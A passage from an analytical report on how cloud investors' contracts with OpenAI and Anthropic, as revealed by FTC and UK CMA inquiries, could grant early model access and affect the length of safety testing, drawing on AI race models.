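In February 2026, Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* describes the two companies' plan to create a "Stateful Runtime Environment" on Bedrock. This software would run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and keep track of what they have already done. AWS also received rights to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that use agents.

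The emphasis on agents made sense in February because Azure still had the exclusive right to host "stateless" requests to OpenAI's models, but Amazon could offer a product that kept track of earlier requests. Microsoft gave up that exclusivity in April.

The right to distribute Frontier lets Amazon sell the platform to its customers, but doesn't by itself entitle Amazon's staff to try OpenAI's next model. The joint runtime is a more plausible route to early access, because if the companies want it to work with a new model on launch day, their engineers have to test it with that model beforehand. Neowin doesn't mention which models Amazon's engineers may use, or when.

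Under Microsoft's April agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI's products normally reach Azure first, so Amazon can't count on being the first cloud provider to sell a new OpenAI model, even if it gets an early copy. The agreement would not stop Amazon's engineers from using that copy to prepare in private.

### What Anthropic published, and what it kept back

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its October prospectus. According to Rijo, the exhibits include five financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, an agreement on investors' rights and a chip lease. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including chip prices, some of the prices at which notes convert into shares, Google's revenue targets and Amazon's units of capacity. US rules allow this for information a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

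Rijo's list does not include the contracts under which Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude and sell it to their customers. Any promise of early access would most likely be in those contracts. They might also contain a parity clause, which would require Anthropic to put each model on a partner's cloud no later than on its own service. The financing agreements deal mainly with the timing of payments, so it is unsurprising that accounts of them do not mention access to models.

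The lack of disclosure is stronger evidence against a broad right than a narrow one. If Amazon had a licence to Claude's weights and training methods, like the one Microsoft has from OpenAI, buyers of Anthropic's shares would want to know. Anthropic warned them about much smaller matters, such as cloud providers knowing its prices. It described its partners as simultaneously "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and said the resulting conflicts were hard to foresee. A broad licence for a competitor would have belonged in the same passage, so Amazon and Google probably do not have one.

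If Amazon's engineers received each model two weeks before launch to install it on Bedrock, Anthropic might consider such a short preview routine and leave it out of a prospectus. It would still be unclear whether Amazon's product teams may use the same copy, and whether a contract sets the date they get it. The same questions are open for OpenAI's models on Azure.

In the table below, "documented" means a company described the term in its own announcement or filing. "Reported" means the term is known from the press or analysts. "Unknown" means the announcements and reports do not show whether the right exists.

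| Right or term | Status | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS customers can fine-tune new Claude models first | Documented | No |
| Amazon's engineers can build with Claude | Documented | Not stated |
| Amazon's chip designers get feedback from Claude's training | Documented | Information only |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft can sell Claude on their clouds | Documented | Not stated |
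| Cloud partners can see Claude's pricing and commercial terms | Reported | No |
| Google can tie funding to Anthropic's revenue | Reported; targets redacted | No |
| Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity | Reported; amounts redacted | No |
| AWS can distribute OpenAI's Frontier | Reported | Not stated |
| Amazon and OpenAI build an agent runtime together | Reported | Not stated |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia can use Claude before release | Unknown | Would do so |
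| An investor has a licence to Claude's weights or methods | Unknown; unlikely for Amazon and Google | Might do so |
| Claude must reach a partner's cloud by launch day | Unknown | Might require early installation |
| Amazon can use OpenAI's models before release | Unknown | Would do so |

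## What did the antitrust inquiries find about early access?

Competition authorities can demand contracts and internal emails that companies never publish. In 2024, officials in the United States and the United Kingdom used this power to study how closely OpenAI and Anthropic were tied to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They found that at least one of Anthropic's investors had rights to some of Anthropic's core technology, and that a contract stopped a developer from launching a model on its own service before the model was available on the investor's cloud. They did not examine how these terms affected safety testing.

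### The FTC's orders to five companies

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. It used a law that lets it compel answers for general research without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The companies supplied material until September 2024. In January 2025 all five commissioners voted to let staff publish a report, according to the FTC.

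The staff did not judge whether any company had broken the law. They had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out many names, figures and quotations, and often wrote of "at least one" partnership without naming it. Their findings are good evidence that some partnership included a given right in 2024, but much weaker evidence that a particular investor has that right now. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement more than once since then.

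The FTC's questions were broad enough to reveal early access. It asked each company for senior managers' documents about any "privileged access" to its partner's products. It also asked how much influence each company had over its partner's decisions to develop, launch or discontinue a product. FTC staff may well have seen documents about unreleased models but been unable to describe them in public.

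### What the cloud companies could see and use

A developer's most valuable property includes its models, training methods and related source code. Staff found that "multiple" partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of this technology, in certain cases with rights to test or sell it.

Only one of the three partnerships involved OpenAI, so at least one of Anthropic's investors must have had some access of this kind. That access need not have included Claude's weights. A right to build Claude into Amazon's services, for example, might fit the staff's description. A broad licence like Microsoft's is still unlikely given Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, but Amazon or Google may have narrower rights that neither company has announced.

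The documents also described direct access to the specifications of advanced models and to the methods used to develop, test and deploy them. An investor that knew how a developer tested its models could repeat the tests or design better ones for its own products. The staff did not specify whether the testing methods covered safety or only speed and quality.

Some of the cloud companies wanted to learn how to make frontier models themselves. One described its partnerships as a "bridge until our own model is competitive". Another hoped to learn the "art" of refining models more quickly than it could alone. Another document mentioned the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

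Not every investor wanted to compete, and executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for their own models as well as their partner's. A company in that position needs its partner's next model for its products, so a delayed release would hurt it more than it would hurt a company that mainly wants to learn. This is an inference from the companies' business interests, and the staff did not report that either company pressed for an early launch.

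The staff gave one public example of how extensive such rights can be. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Satya Nadella said that Microsoft had the people, computers, data and rights to "just do what we were doing in partnership ourselves". This suggests Microsoft already had most of what it needed to continue OpenAI's work, though Nadella was also trying to reassure customers and investors.

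### Embedded engineers and advance notice

In at least one partnership, employees of one company were placed inside the other, where they could develop products with its teams and spend most of their working time. One document recorded an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists help the partner make models run faster, improve fine-tuning, support training and study new designs. An employee supporting a training run might still not be allowed to share the model with product teams at their own company.

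At least one partnership also gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The FTC did not disclose which decisions counted as important in the public version of its report. They may well include model launches, but advance notice would not by itself let the cloud company stop a launch. FTC staff also reported that partners varied in how much they used such rights.

Even a large investor may get little notice of a company's decisions. The UK authorities later found that, in November 2023, OpenAI's board told Microsoft about Altman's dismissal less than an hour before announcing it. Microsoft either had no right to earlier notice of such a decision or had a right that did not help it much.

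Microsoft briefly had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board but gave up the seat in July 2024. A spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information and that regular meetings would "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". Microsoft may therefore have discussed safety with OpenAI outside the formal testing of any one model, but the FTC report does not describe those meetings.

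### The parity clause

The most specific finding about releases is that a parity clause in at least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own API. Staff explained that the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own service by keeping substantially better models there.

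One cloud company listed the kinds of parity it had sought from an AI developer. It wanted to receive new models and updates at the same time as another service, whose name the FTC blacked out, and called this a "core ask". It also asked for equal features, customer support, regional availability, prices and marketing, and equal pay for the developer's salespeople when they sold through its cloud. The developer may not have accepted all of these requests.

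A same-day launch would satisfy the clause as staff described it, whereas Microsoft's April 2026 agreement with OpenAI normally gives Azure the first launch. Neither the agreement nor the clause as published sets a deadline for finishing a model.

A cloud provider has to install a large model before offering it, so the parity clause is good evidence that at least one investor needed some pre-release access in 2024. Staff did not say when the investor received the model or who could use it.

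The clause about the developer's own API could have been in any of the three partnerships. FTC staff also mentioned terms requiring parity with "other cloud partners". These were probably in Anthropic's contracts, because in 2024 Anthropic sold Claude through both Amazon and Google, while OpenAI had to host all its models on Azure. It is still unconfirmed whether Claude had to be on a partner's cloud by launch day, but the FTC's findings make this more plausible than the companies' announcements do.

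A developer might also choose to prioritize launches on cloud platforms even if no contract requires it. One company told the FTC that its developer partner intended to prioritize these launches over those on the developer's own services. Big cloud companies already have thousands of business customers, so a developer short of sales staff could have good reasons to do this. A simultaneous launch is therefore poor evidence that a contract required it.

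### What two commissioners objected to

Two of the five commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from its fifth section, in which staff discussed the partnerships' possible effects on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a study of only three partnerships, finished within a year, was too limited to support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. The staff had admitted that analyzing effects on competition was beyond the report's scope. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

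This is a fair objection to the staff's predictions, but it does little to weaken the findings about access. The embedded engineers, advance notice and parity clause all appear in the fourth section, which describes the deals' terms. Ferguson did not dissent from that section and thought the company documents had added valuable insights.

Holyoak (2025) shared these concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* and proposed also asking whether contracts between cloud companies and developers include design requirements that restrict free speech. Holyoak was concerned about censorship rather than dangerous models, but to answer the question officials would have to read any contract terms about how a model should behave, which might include safety terms.

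### How the UK decides whether an investment is a merger

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated five AI deals between 2023 and 2025. It mainly examined whether a large technology company had gained enough influence over a developer for the deal to count as a merger.

UK law recognises three levels of control. At the lowest, "material influence", an investor can affect a company's commercial policy but cannot dictate it. With "de facto control", the investor can determine that policy without owning a majority of the votes. The highest level is a controlling interest. The CMA can examine a deal when an investor first gains one of these levels of control or moves from a lower level to a higher one.

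The investor does not need to own shares. A contract can be enough if it makes one company economically dependent on the other, according to *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the decisions. For example, a developer that could get computers from only one supplier might have to follow that supplier's wishes.

The deal must also be large enough. In the Anthropic cases, the developer had to have more than £70 million in annual UK sales, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. There is also a four-month time limit, which normally runs from when the deal is completed or when the important facts become public. The CMA decides whether a deal would substantially reduce competition only if the deal passes these tests.

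| Deal | Decision | Why the case closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft–Mistral** | May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| **Microsoft–Inflection** | September 2024 | It was a merger, but did not substantially reduce competition |
| **Amazon–Anthropic** | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| **Google–Anthropic** | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
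| **Microsoft–OpenAI** | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence, but had not gained de facto control |

### Mistral and Inflection

Microsoft invested €15 million in the French developer Mistral and offered Mistral's models to its own customers, and Mistral agreed to develop its next model on Azure, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Partnership with Mistral AI Survives UK CMA Scrutiny*. Fortune (2024) reported that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its inquiry into the partnership because Microsoft could not "materially influence" Mistral's commercial policy.

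The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) set a test for later cases based on whether a developer has come to depend on a contract for computing or distribution. Under this test, Microsoft's access to Mistral's models mattered less than whether Mistral could manage without Microsoft.

In the Inflection deal, by contrast, Microsoft hired much of the developer's team in March 2024, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. FTC staff noted that deals of this type usually also include a licence to the company's technology. The law firm Weil cites the case as an example of how hiring a team can amount to acquiring an "enterprise", the legal term for a business that can take part in a merger. Data Phoenix reported that the CMA decided the deal was a merger but would not substantially reduce competition.

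An investor that hires a developer's researchers gets their knowledge of unfinished models and methods without a right to early access. It also becomes responsible for testing what the team builds next, so there is no longer a separate developer whose schedule it could shorten.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists the deal's main terms at the time. Anthropic had made a long-term commitment to offer future generations of Claude on Bedrock, and had given Amazon a non-exclusive licence to use its models in Amazon's own services. When Amazon described its engineers' use of Claude in April 2026, it did not say whether a contract guaranteed their access, but the CMA's decision shows that Amazon had access under a licence in 2024.

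Amazon said that its developers would use the models through Bedrock. This sounds more like an ordinary cloud customer's access than a right to take the weights and modify them. The published terms include no provision for the licence to begin before a model's release. But the CMA redacted the sentence after the commitment on future models, which could contain a delivery date or parity term.

Amazon also had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on "significant business issues", and to raise concerns about them. The CMA redacted the examples of such issues. A launch might well be one, so Amazon could perhaps have asked Anthropic to launch sooner, but Anthropic could have refused, since a right to advise is not a veto. The CMA never decided whether these rights amounted to material influence, because the deal was too small in the UK to qualify as a merger.

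Google had similar consultation rights under a side letter it first signed with Anthropic in October 2022. The CMA discovered these rights only in April 2024, through its work on Amazon's deal. If the regulator could be unaware of them for 18 months, the public could easily miss a term about early access.

The CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic could also get computing power and reach customers through Amazon. The CMA found no evidence in the companies' internal documents that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

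The documents showed "significant levels of contact" between Google and Anthropic, mostly technical and related to supplying computers and selling Claude through Vertex AI. That was reassuring on the question of control. But engineers preparing to sell a model through Vertex AI might receive it before release, and the CMA had no reason to record any such access.

The CMA's decision on Google's deal lists no licence for Google to use Claude in its own products, although the decision on Amazon's deal lists one for Amazon. The deleted passages could contain such a licence, but the CMA described the two deals in much the same format and would probably have listed it among the main terms. Google also had less need for one because it already had Gemini.

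### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA started looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave. The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI during the crisis.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes terms that the companies had not fully explained in public. OpenAI had a duty to disclose certain information to Microsoft, but the CMA redacted the specifics. If the duty covered models still in development, it would help establish when Microsoft's access to a model begins, which the joint announcements left unclear. The companies also had arrangements to help Microsoft build "newly developed" technology into its software. That could mean a finished but unreleased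 model, or one that OpenAI had just launched.

The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI talked to Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computing had also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

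These examples are about which companies OpenAI could work with and what it could sell. None of the published ones involves Microsoft asking for a model sooner or objecting to a safety test. The many deleted passages could include such a case, but the published evidence shows Microsoft holding back some of OpenAI's business rather than hurrying its releases.

OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. It said that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products. This is the most direct statement about safety in the decision, but it deserves only moderate weight because OpenAI had an interest in appearing independent and later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft could pressure it. Microsoft also acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's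 policy since 2019.

The CMA accepted that OpenAI chose its own models and research, and could act against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors and other suppliers of computing. Microsoft's support had helped Altman return during the 2023 crisis, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was not decisive. In January 2025 Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which made OpenAI less dependent on it.

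So Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but not control. It was too late for the CMA to review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, and that influence had not since grown into control. The CMA stressed that closing the case did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

Critics argued that government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth may have affected the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. They noted that the decision came a day after the inquiry's launch. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) confirms this, but also shows that the CMA had invited comments 15 months earlier. The CMA collected internal documents in the meantime, so the one-day gap is weak evidence that it rushed the case.

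The European Commission considered the same investment in 2024. In May, Fortune reported that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the deal fell short of a takeover. France's competition authority had opened a wider inquiry into generative AI in February. It was to cover Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

### Why safety testing fell outside the inquiries

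Competition law is meant to stop companies from gaining too much market power or abusing it. The CMA worried that Microsoft might restrict other companies' access to OpenAI's models, which could harm Microsoft's rivals in cloud services and office software. FTC staff worried that cloud companies would use developers' secrets to build competing products, or make it too expensive for developers to switch to another cloud.

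From a competition standpoint, early access is a problem when one company has it and its rivals do not. If OpenAI gave an untested model to every cloud company on the same day, much of the competition concern would disappear. But the safety risk would probably grow, because more people could use the model before anyone had finished checking it.

Competition officials may also see speed as a benefit. The CMA wrote that partnerships can help developers bring models to market "faster and on a broader basis". More computers can make a developer faster without weakening its safety tests, and may even improve them. A developer can also save time by skipping tests. The CMA did not need to distinguish between these two sources of speed to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

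None of the questions in the FTC's orders mentioned safety testing. The orders did request documents about launch decisions, which could have included an email from an investor complaining about a delay. But staff were studying market power and might not have thought such an email worth reporting, or might have been unable to publish it. Its absence from the report is therefore only weak evidence that investors put no pressure on safety work.

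Competition authorities can treat lower quality as a harm, and a less safe model might count as lower quality, but they would have to show that weaker competition was the cause. Suppose Microsoft had persuaded OpenAI to drop two weeks of tests so that a model could launch alongside a new version of Copilot. The CMA could have used this as evidence of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI without having to find out what the missing tests might have caught.

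## How could access rights shorten or lengthen safety testing?

An investor can affect safety testing without asking for fewer tests. For example, if OpenAI and Microsoft agree to launch a model on the same day, Microsoft's engineers need the model early enough to build their product. Any fix OpenAI makes after sharing it may create more work for them. Other terms in the same deals could give testers more time. Known contract terms and economic models show how these effects could arise, but not how often they do.

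### A launch schedule with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has a near-final model on day 0 and needs 56 days to test its safety. Its investor-partner needs 35 days for integration (building the model into a product and checking that the product works). The two companies have promised customers a joint launch on day 70. These numbers are invented.

To be ready by day 70, the partner has to receive the model on day 35. The window for testing before the partner has access therefore closes that day, although the developer's testers continue for another 21 days, until day 56.

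If the testers find nothing serious, both companies launch on time without cutting any tests. But if the developer has to retrain the model on day 50 to fix a dangerous weakness, the retrained model may behave differently, and the partner may have to restart its 35 days of integration work with only 20 days left. If it does, either the launch slips by 15 days, to day 85, or the partner does less work, perhaps by dropping some of its own checks. The developer could also postpone the fix until after the launch.

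The developer could instead hand over the model only after testing ends. Integration would then run from day 56 to day 91, so the launch would come 21 days later than planned, whatever the testers found. With an early handover, the launch stays on schedule if the testers find nothing, while a fix on day 40 delays it by five days, a fix on day 50 by 15 and a fix on day 56 by 21. The launch never comes later than day 91, so early handover usually saves time. However, it also means that each late safety fix delays the launch, and the people who judge whether a weakness is serious may know how long the delay would be.

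The delay depends on how much work the partner has to repeat. If all 15 days of work carried over to the retrained model, the partner would still finish on day 70. Adding a classifier outside the model might delay the partner by only a day or two. A developer in a hurry might therefore add a classifier even when retraining would fix the problem better.

The table shows how contract terms change the dates, assuming the developer can make the fix and repeat the affected tests by day 56.

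| Terms | Partner receives model | Launch if testers find nothing | Launch after a fix on day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint launch, early delivery** | Day 35 | Day 70 | Day 85 |
| **Joint launch, delivery after testing** | Day 56 | Day 91 | Day 91 |
| **Separate launches allowed, early delivery** | Day 35 | Day 70 | Developer on day 70, partner on day 85 |
| **Joint launch, but partner only hosts the model (10 days' work)** | Day 60 | Day 70 | Day 70 |

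A parity clause like the one FTC staff described resembles the last case because it covers only the partner's cloud. If installation takes less than the 14 days between the end of testing and the launch, the clause creates no pressure to shorten testing. That pressure arises when the partner also wants its own products ready on launch day.

A contract could protect testing by requiring the partner to accept safety fixes at any time, or by letting the developer launch alone if the partner isn't ready. It could also undermine testing by charging the developer for changes after a certain date. The companies have not announced terms like these. The closest term is Microsoft's apparent right to turn down an OpenAI product, which OpenAI can then launch on another cloud.

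### What a delay costs the developer

Whether a developer accepts a 15-day delay depends partly on what it would lose, such as funding tied to milestones. Google, for example, has the right to tie some of its investment in Anthropic to revenue. If Anthropic were slightly short of a revenue target with a month to go, launching a popular model two weeks sooner might make up the difference. If it had already met the target, or had no chance of meeting it, the target would give it no reason to hurry.

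The loss is also smaller than the payment, because the developer gives up shares in return for the money. Suppose Google's last $10 billion arrived a month late and Anthropic borrowed that amount for the month at 9% a year, the normal rate on its Broadcom notes. The delay would cost about $75 million in interest. If Google withdrew the money altogether, Anthropic would have to find another buyer for the shares, perhaps at a lower price. A developer with little cash and no other investors might go bankrupt without the payment, so the same term would put far more pressure on it.

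Amazon's targets for computing capacity do not reward Anthropic for launching early. An investor could even reward a developer for waiting, by paying it when it completes its safety tests.

A fixed computing bill makes it more expensive to delay a release but cheaper to run safety tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a week and use $60 million of computing power. Waiting a week would cost a developer $40 million if it pays only for the computing it uses, but $100 million if its bill is fixed and it finds no other use for the machines. The developer with a fixed bill could run safety tests on those machines at almost no extra cost. This effect does not depend on early access, because a developer without investors would face the same incentive if it had signed a long cloud contract.

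Competition between an investor's own models and its partner's could lengthen or shorten safety testing. Google loses less if Claude is late because it can sell Gemini. But a developer may hurry to launch first if it thinks its investor is using inside information to copy its ideas and catch up. FTC staff found that one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer updates. Early in one partnership, a cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the partners might share.

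Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fear falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, and that attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. But the participants were not running companies, and the risk they built up was only to themselves, so this is weak evidence about how a developer would schedule a launch.

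### How the same deals could give testers more time

A developer with plenty of money can afford to lose a few weeks of sales to safety testing, but it may instead spend the money on training larger models sooner. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. It cites Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example of a cloud company subsidising a particular customer.

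In one model of competing AI developers, cheaper computing for everyone makes a disaster more likely if better performance makes a system sufficiently harder to keep safe. A small discount for one developer can have the same effect. A very large discount for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend heavily on safety.

FTC staff found that some partners got much larger discounts than certain publicly advertised ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have rich backers, and neither has driven the other out of the race. Their situation is closer to one where computing is cheaper for all the leading developers, so the model gives little reason to expect investors' support to lengthen testing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reached a similarly mixed result. In its model, giving each company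 more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of companies competing.

Early access can help safety testing more directly by adding testers. In the hypothetical schedule, the partner could give its security team access from day 10 but its product team access only from day 56, so the developer would keep its full testing window. The developer would have 36 days to fix and retest the model if a weakness were reported on day 20, but only one day if it were reported on day 55. The benefit therefore depends on how early the partner reports weaknesses and whether the developer has enough staff to deal with them.

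A second review can catch problems that appear only in the partner's product. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one developer selling access to its model to several competing companies. Each company can pay for more safety training and loses money if the model misbehaves in its product, for example if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer does not bear these losses directly.

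Tsoy found that competition generally leads the companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, because its fees do not capture all the benefit. An investor-partner that owns part of the developer and also sells products built on its AI model would have a reason to correct this, though Tsoy did not study shared ownership. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. A partner has a clear commercial reason to check for rude or wrong answers, but less reason to spend weeks checking whether the AI model could help build a weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

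A second reviewer may not improve safety if each company leaves the work to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a single developer and a company that builds on its AI model. Tsoy found that weak safety rules can lower their investment in safety, but did not find this effect in the model with competing companies.

Finally, a joint launch can delay the developer's release. If the partner receives the model on day 56 and launches on day 91, the developer's testers have another 35 days before the public can use it. They might find something the planned tests missed, or they might have moved on to the next model. If they found a serious weakness on day 70, the partner might have to start again and delay the launch to day 105.

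### Why competing developers might cut safety work

Investors matter less if rivals would have pushed the developer to hurry anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this pressure, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and avoids a disaster with probability *s*.

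In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. They call *e* "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins as long as the win is safe, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks another team's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The expected cost is ε/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, because the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and has made its own AI more dangerous. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

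*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a precaution level of *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger can increase when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two teams with *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

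The race model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic release new AI models every few months and the company that comes second can still make money. The race model is therefore more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, made a broader argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that also covers races without a finish line. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and that careful development takes time and money. For simplicity, they often treated companies as caring only about profit, though they didn't think this was realistic.

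In their account, all the companies may be better off if everyone develops AI carefully, but each has a reason to cut back if it expects the others to do so. A company should take care if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

A company's estimate of the chance that its rival will take care is *p*. The company's payoff is *a* if both take care, *b* if only it does, *c* if only its rival does and *d* if neither does. Companies are more likely to take care when they trust each other more, when *a* or *b* rises, or when *c* or *d* falls. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting mistaken beliefs about AI's risks, doing research together, allowing more outside oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

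Drug companies gain from speed but have mostly avoided a race to the bottom on safety, probably because regulators, courts and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. In some industries, companies that enter later do better than the pioneers. If that were true of AI, developers would have less reason to cut tests.

An investor can change *b*, the payoff to a developer that keeps testing while its rival launches. Funding that doesn't depend on sales raises *b*. A revenue deadline or a promise to launch with a partner on a fixed date lowers it.

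### What changes when rivals share an investor

Microsoft and Amazon have each invested, or agreed to invest, in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in both loses less than a developer does when the other developer overtakes it. Suppose the investor owned 15% of one developer and 5% of the other, and winning would be worth the same to either developer. If the second developer won, the investor would still get a third of what it would have received if the first had won, so its enmity would be two-thirds instead of 1. In the two-team example, that would raise the chosen level of safety from 0.5 to 0.75.

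But developers decide when to launch, and one developer's managers usually gain little from the other's success. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show why this matters. They extended the model of Armstrong and colleagues to a case in which the winner gives a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. This multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

where *d* is 0 if the losing team values the donation as much as its own victory and 1 if the donation is worth nothing to it. If the winner gives away half the prize and *d* is 0, enmity halves. If *d* is 1, enmity stays the same. An ordinary investor that takes part of the winner's profits resembles the second case, because the losing developer gets none of that money. A shared investor therefore reduces the pressure to race only if it can influence the developers' schedules, and Amazon's shares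 in Anthropic have almost no voting rights.

A more recent model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), suggests what a shared investor might want. In it, three labs choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each has an incentive to go faster than would be best for the group, because it may take the commercial prize from the others and bears only a third of the danger it adds.

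In the main example, Gan assumes that racing at full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe. Removing the prize for speed cuts this to 12%, and a common rule that sets the pace for all three labs cuts it to 6%. Removing the prize seems to matter less if Gan first makes each lab bear all the danger it creates. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

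An investor with equal stakes in all three labs would not care which one won, and a catastrophe would wipe out all its stakes, so it should prefer the common rule. This is an inference, since Gan did not model investors or the labs' revenue from customers. Amazon earns money from selling Claude now, which gives it a reason to want the next version soon. Gan also found that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, so an investor that slowed only one developer might not reduce the overall risk by much.

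A shared investor may also learn how far ahead each developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that passing this information on would be dangerous, but *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that developers may compete less if they learn they are far apart and may cut corners if they learn they are close.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason to share information. In their model, two profit-seeking companies may slow down voluntarily if the risk of disaster is high enough. This becomes harder if each can hide its progress until release, because one may build a lead before the other can respond. An investor could in theory assure each company that the other was not secretly ahead, but this would probably breach confidentiality terms and worry competition authorities.

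*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that companies will race however large the potential catastrophe. It assumes that the winner gains a large, lasting advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies earn continuous profits that a disaster would end, so each has something to protect. Their model seems closer to ordinary AI releases, in which a company that loses one round can compete in the next. The more pessimistic model may fit better if one company is about to build a system its rivals could never match.

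### What company records could show

Each route should leave different evidence in test plans, contracts and internal messages.

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint launch** | Staff plan tests backwards from the partner's date | Tests end before the partner's product team gets the model |
| **Cost of late changes** | After handover, the developer postpones more fixes until after launch | The developer retrains models as readily after handover as before |
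| **Milestone-tied funding** | Launches cluster just before revenue deadlines and have shorter tests | Tests are equally long before and after deadlines |
| **Fixed computing bills** | Managers cite the cost of idle computers when they shorten tests | Testers get the idle computers |
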